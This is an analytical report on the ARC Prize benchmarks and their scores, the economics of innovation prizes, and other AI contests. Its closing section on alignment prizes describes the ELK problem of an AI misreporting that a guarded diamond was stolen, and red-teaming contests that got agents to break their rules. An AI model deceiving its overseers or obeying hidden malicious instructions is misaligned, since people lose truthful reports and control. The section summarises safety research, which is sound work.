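By September, ARC Prize was publishing separate scores for two kinds of harness. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% for $19,000 with the adapter. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Standard runs were cheaper when the model reasoned more per move, because it played better and needed fewer moves. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra cost $48,000 and scored 38.6%.

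The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* reports December scores with the standard harness of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With their adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. The adapter scores are probably the better guide to what AI can do, since the adapter is closer to how people use these models. The standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but it penalises those that rely on reasoning they can no longer access.

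Scores from systems built for these games are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past moves and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35% on the public games, without any change to its weights. The team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Public scores are also weak evidence that a system can learn new games. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

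### Whether the labs made the prize unnecessary

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2024 | The ARChitects (contest) | 53.5% | About $0.10 per task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, before release | 75.7% | $26 per task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, before release, 172 times the computing | 87.5% | $4,560 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC (contest) | 24.03% | $0.20 per task |
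| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model (contest) | 91.25% | Within Kaggle's limits |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | About $475 per game |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | About $340 per game |
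| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Tufa Labs (contest) | 72.56% | Within Kaggle's limits |

Commercial models got high scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 before contest entries did, so the contest wasn't needed to show that AI could solve these puzzles. It added cheap programs that anyone can inspect and run, and the gap between its entries and commercial models narrowed. Tufa Labs' 72.56% is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, although Tufa Labs built its system for these games and ran it on a different hidden set.

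Cost also matters because the foundation's definition of AGI requires human efficiency. The foundation paid its ARC-AGI-3 testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, which comes to at most about $21 per game. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than most testers, but its best run cost at least 16 times as much per game.

### Whether the scores measure progress toward AGI

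The best evidence for the tests is that scores rose sharply when reasoning models arrived. From GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4o in 2024, scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% to 5%, even though the models had grown enormously. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18% with the same simple prompt as GPT-4o, and o3 scored 75.7% a few months later. ARC Prize (2025) says that the benchmark "pinpointed the arrival" of these systems. ARC Prize is assessing its own test, but the pattern is what one would expect from a test that measures adaptation rather than stored knowledge.

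In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents they published with new models. This made the test an industry standard but also gave the companies a reason to train for it.

Some models appear to have seen a lot of ARC data. ARC datasets store colours as numbers, and ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think the numbers without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and correctly matched magenta to 6. It may have learned the colour code from public ARC tasks, which had been online since 2019, so this doesn't show that any hidden answers leaked.

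But a company can prepare a model for the hidden tasks without having the answers. Like NVARC, it can generate millions of similar puzzles, then have a model solve them and train on the reasoning that worked. With enough practice puzzles, the hidden tasks are less new to the model and require less adaptation. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose, but can't say how much the practice raised scores.

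The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a similar complaint about custom software, from an observer who said Poetiq's method might not transfer to real work. Poetiq answered that its ARC solver was specialised but the wider system behind it was meant for general use.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones. That makes the test harder to prepare for, but a company could still train on thousands of invented games, and outside testers can't see whether it did.

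GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a famous open problem in mathematics but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that untrained people can finish. The harness caused a large part of the trouble. Someone relying on that score in July 2026 would have badly underestimated the model. The foundation can reply that companies have plenty of training data for mathematics and can check answers automatically, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. This distinction is reasonable, but it means the score is a poor guide to AI's practical effects.

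Critics can also object that the foundation replaces each test once AI beats it. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 passed 85%. The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 99.9% in less than six months. The foundation replies that it always intended to change the test, because it wants to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Mitchell had also asked for hidden tasks that keep changing, to protect against Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

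The reply is consistent, but it makes any single score hard to interpret. The ARC-AGI-3 paper said that an AI would beat the test by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% appears to meet that standard. Yet a perfect score doesn't establish AGI under Chollet's criterion, because someone may still invent another kind of task that is easy for people but not for AI. How long each version goes unbeaten may be more informative than the scores, though that also depends on how hard companies try to beat it.

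The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. This could conflict with Chollet's criterion, since most people rarely come up with such ideas. Unless ordinary people can do the new tasks easily, a low AI score on ARC-AGI-4 won't show that AI still lacks something people have.

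## What economists' studies and other AI contests show about prizes

The ARC Prize's own results can't show how much progress it caused, because nobody knows how the field would have progressed since 2024 without it. Economists have studied the effects of prizes in settings where comparison is easier, but there is little evidence. Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that has run more than 100 prizes and so has an interest in the answer, concedes that few studies have convincingly tested what would have happened without a prize.

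The theory is more developed. A funder who gives a grant has to guess who can do the work. With a prize, people who think they can reach the goal come forward, and the funder pays only if someone succeeds. The entrants bear the cost of failure. Because they compete, they may also duplicate work and keep useful findings secret. In a 1983 model that Challenge Works summarises, the economist Brian Wright compared prizes with patents and research contracts. In the model, a prize works better than a patent if the funder knows roughly what the invention is worth and what it will cost to develop. Otherwise a patent is better, because the market then sets the reward.

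AGI fits this model badly, since nobody knows what it is worth or what it will cost. The ARC Prize avoids the problem by paying for a score on hidden puzzles, which a computer can check. But the score leaves out much of what the founders want, above all a method that also works on other problems. In *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes*, Galasso, Virag and Mitchell start from the fact that large prizes usually let winners keep their patents. Challenge Works explains that this can help because the cash rewards what the sponsor could specify in advance and the market rewards the rest. The ARC Prize makes winners give their code away, which removes most of the market reward. A team gets the same score prize whether its method works on many problems or only on coloured grids. Only the paper prizes, which human judges award, can correct for this.

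### Why people enter

If someone had been certain to win the $600,000 Grand Prize in 2024, it would have averaged about $420 for each of the 1,430 teams, or one day's pay at $50 an hour. The $125,000 that the organisers guaranteed comes to about $87 per team. A strong team with a 5% chance of the Grand Prize could expect $30,000 on average, but at most 20 teams could have had that chance, so money can't explain why the other 1,400 took part.

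Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School told Xconomy in 2009 that people in most competitions spend far more than they can win back. He thought they also cared about status, learning from rivals and having fun.

In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) estimated what entrants' effort cost in 57 Kaggle contests. They inferred an average of $171 per submission from when teams stopped submitting. In most of the contests, the total cost to all entrants exceeded the prize. At that rate, the 15,154 submissions to the 2025 ARC contest would have cost $2.6 million, against a $1 million purse. This method may overstate the total, because $171 is the average for all possible submissions. In the model, teams quit when the next submission looks too expensive, so the ones they make tend to cost less than that.

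In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the Progressive Automotive X Prize as it happened, watching the main events, interviewing teams and organisers, and running surveys. The prize offered $10 million for mass-producible cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the purse. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. Many entrants said winning was not a significant motive and instead mentioned publicity, new markets and fun.

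Murray also found that organisers underestimate the work of running a prize. The X Prize began with one class of vehicle and one race, then split into two divisions and added two more races. Murray considers such changes almost inevitable, but warns that organisers must respect people who have already committed themselves. The ARC Prize faced the same problem between March and June 2026, when it changed how it would divide the ARC-AGI-2 money. Because Murray studied a single prize with no comparison group, we can't tell whether the teams would have built their cars anyway.

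### Whether prizes cause inventions

Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, come closer to an answer by studying prizes for farm machinery. Between 1839 and 1939, the Royal Agricultural Society of England received 15,032 entries at its annual shows and made 1,986 awards. It announced most prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, for example by using them to harvest a working farm.

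Simply comparing fields with and without prizes would be misleading, because a society may offer prizes where progress is already fast. But between 1856 and 1872, the Society rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle: tillage and drainage in the first year, cultivating and harvesting crops in the second, and preparing crops for market and feeding cattle in the third. Inventions were unlikely to follow the same cycle by chance, so if patents in a field rose when its turn came, the prizes were probably the cause.

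During the rotation, each extra medal offered was associated with 8% more patents in its field and 18% more patents that the owners later paid £50 to renew, a sign that they were valuable. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. The typical cash prize was only about a third of the price of one machine, but a winner could advertise the Society's approval.

Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the shows. Brunt and colleagues suggest that people learned from the prizes where the Society thought improvement was needed. This is the best historical support for the ARC founders' argument that a prize can work by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

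The evidence has weak points. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents over the whole century, and some of the medal results weakened once they accounted for cash prizes. Inventors may have patented more because they were about to show their machines in public, or they may have held inventions back until their field's turn. In their 2011 working paper, the researchers concluded that inventors switching from other fields could not explain the gain, but in the abstract of their published article (2012), they wrote that such switching could explain part of it.

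Some of the Society's prizes also went unclaimed. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, but the judges withheld the medal because no entry worked well enough. The Society kept the competition open, and an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won the following year. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence that a field has stalled, although Knoop proposed treating each month without an ARC winner as a sign of stalled progress.

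Another English society, the Royal Society of Arts, had less success. It at first refused prizes to patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, which covers several thousand of its prizes between 1750 and 1850, reports that inventors of commercially valuable items usually patented them instead of seeking prizes. The Agricultural Society let its winners hold patents. In this respect the ARC Prize is more like the Society of Arts, and MindsAI, like those inventors, bypassed the prize in 2024 by keeping its code private.

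### How many entrants a contest needs

Economists have often advised sponsors to limit entry, because each extra rival lowers everyone's chance of winning and so gives them less reason to work hard. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani tested this in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), using data from TopCoder, a site where programmers solve problems against the clock. TopCoder split its entrants into groups of up to 20 and gave every group the same three problems and 75 minutes to work. The number who turned up varied, so the researchers could compare the results of large and small groups on the same problem. They had 9,661 such results.

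Each extra rival lowered the average score by about five points, on problems typically worth 250 to 1,000. The effect on the best score depended on the problem:

- On problems from a single field, such as simple mathematics, each extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points.
- On problems that combined several fields, each extra rival raised the best score by about 2 points.

Programmers know how to approach the first kind, so extra rivals mostly discourage one another. Nobody knows which approach will work on the second kind, so more attempts raise the chance that one will be very good. If each entrant has a 1% chance of finding the right idea, 100 entrants have a 63% chance that at least one will.

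That calculation assumes that entrants try different things. ARC entrants often use similar methods, as in 2020, when many relied on brute-force search. The publication rule may reduce the variety further, because later teams build on the same code. If Chollet and colleagues were right in January 2026 that engineering had become the main obstacle on ARC-AGI-2, the problem had become more like those where extra entrants help least.

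TopCoder's problems took 75 minutes, and its staff already knew the answers. Most groups had 15 to 20 people, so the results can't predict what happens when thousands of teams work for months. Discouragement may also affect the best entrants least. In a later TopCoder study, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) found that facing more rivals made most programmers do worse but made the most skilled do better.

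### Leaderboards, milestones and large prizes

A live leaderboard can discourage teams that are far behind, but it also shows other teams how much they need to improve. All 57 Kaggle contests that Lemus and Marshall studied had one, so they simulated the same contests without it. In the simulations, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%, though it lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests. It helped most when submissions were expensive and scores varied widely, both of which are true of ARC.

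The researchers also ran 44 small contests for students, with a leaderboard in half of them. The contests with a leaderboard got 32 more submissions on average and had higher top scores. The students were fitting a curve to win a $50 gift card, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) asked whether sponsors should pay the whole prize at the end. Early work seems pointless when rivals have months to overtake it. A payment midway gives teams a reason to start sooner, but it also raises the early scores, which can discourage other teams. In the simulations in their 2023 preprint, the best simple design achieved the same performance with 52% of the money. The most effective scheme paid one prize to the first team to pass a set score and another to the final leader. A randomised trial with students also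 found gains.

The ARC-AGI-3 track's two milestone prizes are based on similar reasoning, but they make up only 9% of its $850,000. When Lemus and Marshall looked for one split that would work across all their contests, they allocated 25% to 30% of the money to prizes awarded before the end. But they also cite a contrary result from a laboratory experiment, in which a single final prize raised effort by 41% compared with intermediate prizes.

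Giving more of the money to the winner might also address the complaint that entrants tune their programs to the test. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) models a contest in which people can either do creative work or game the metric. In the model, fewer people game it when the gap between the top and lower prizes is larger. Graff Zivin and Lyons ran a randomised innovation contest and found that winner-takes-all pay did not reduce output on average and suited riskier work better. If these findings apply to ARC, splitting $275,000 among the eight best scores in 2026 was a step in the wrong direction. But no one has tested the model on ARC entries, and a team can also win first place by tuning.

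### Four other AI contests

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million in 2006 for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Boudreau and colleagues count 5,169 individuals and teams that made submissions. The company also paid yearly progress prizes of $50,000, whose winners had to publish their methods. A merged team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the main prize in 2009 by blending a very large number of models. In 2012, Netflix engineers said that the company had adopted two methods from the first progress prize but never the full winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Netflix had also moved to streaming, where predicted star ratings mattered less.

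The Hutter Prize is the closest precedent for ARC, since it is also based on a theory of intelligence and limits computing power. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched it in 2006 to reward programs that compress text from Wikipedia. A program can store text in less space if it can predict what comes next, and Hutter argues that good prediction requires understanding. Since 2020, entrants have had to compress a one-gigabyte file on a single processor core, without a GPU. The size of the program counts toward the total, so nobody can hide the text inside it. The pool is €500,000, but each 1% improvement earns only €5,000, and the four awards from 2021 to 2024 came to less than €30,000. Over the same period, the main advance in predicting text came from companies building LLMs, which predict far better than the winning programs but are much too large for the contest.

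The Vesuvius Challenge was a clearer success. In March 2023, the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Brent Seales asked for software to read scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius had turned to charcoal in AD 79. The scrolls are too fragile to unroll, so entrants worked from X-ray scans. The organisers offered $700,000 for four legible passages by the end of the year, and smaller prizes for published progress. One entrant, Casey Handmer, noticed a faint crackled texture where there was ink. Luke Farritor, a student, trained a model to find that texture and won $40,000 for reading the first letters. Farritor, Youssef Nader and Julian Schilliger then combined their methods and won the main prize. In May 2025, the organisers paid $60,000 for the first title read inside a sealed scroll, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus.

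In November 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets set aside $10 million for the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. Half was for a publicly shared model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. As with ARC, entrants to its Kaggle rounds run open models offline on limited hardware. Project Numina won the first round in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems, and a team from NVIDIA won the second in April 2025 by solving 34 of 50 harder problems. Both teams released models and training data for others to use. In July 2025, closed models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. A third Kaggle round opened in November 2025 with much stronger GPUs.

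| Contest | Goal | Limits on entrants | Openness | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | 10% better rating predictions | Fixed dataset, any hardware | Winners published their methods | Netflix used two early methods, not the final system |
| Hutter Prize | Smaller compressed Wikipedia text | One processor core, no GPU | Winners publish code | Mostly in later compression programs |
| Vesuvius Challenge | Legible text from burnt scrolls | Deadline, any hardware | Winners publish code | Scholars read the text, and later entrants reuse the tools |
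| AIMO Prize | Olympiad gold with a public model | Offline, fixed GPUs in Kaggle rounds | Winners publish models and code | Open models and training data for mathematics |

A prize is much easier to justify when the answer itself is valuable, as it was in the Vesuvius Challenge. Scholars wanted the text, which would have been just as useful if the winning software had worked on nothing else. Nobody needs the solution to an ARC puzzle, so the ARC Prize has to produce methods that work elsewhere to be justified. AIMO falls in between, since its answers are already known but many people want good open models for mathematics.

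### Prizes for alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. A prize for this work is hard to design because a dangerous system and a safe one may give the same answers on a test.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a prize contest for proposals in early 2022. The problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, was how to train a model to report what it knows rather than what looks right to a person. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI should tell the people watching that the diamond is gone, even though they still see one. Entrants proposed training methods, and the researchers looked for a case in which each would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 through 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, or about $1,400 per proposal. That is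 more than three times the ARC Grand Prize's $420 per team. No one solved the problem, but the organisers said that several entries contained ideas new to them. They said most entries explored approaches they had already considered, and that the proposals were more similar to each other than they had expected.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, also from 2022, had a goal a computer could check. It asked for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger, since such tasks might reveal dangers that grow with scale. The organisers set aside $250,000 and received just under 100 submissions. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 and none of the larger ones. They sorted the winning tasks by likely cause, such as a model repeating a memorised famous phrase even when told to change a word. Google researchers soon tried the 11 tasks on a larger model and found that performance kept falling on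 only four. The clear test had let the organisers reward a real pattern, but much of that pattern did not hold in the larger model.

Two contests in 2025 paid for finding or measuring failures. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench divided $250,000 among eight new safety tests, including one that measures how well AI agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The security company Gray Swan, working with the UK AI Security Institute, offered $171,800 to people who could make AI agents break their rules. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers got all 22 models to break their rules and found that attacks on one model often worked on others. They also found little connection between a model's size or general ability and how well it resisted attacks.
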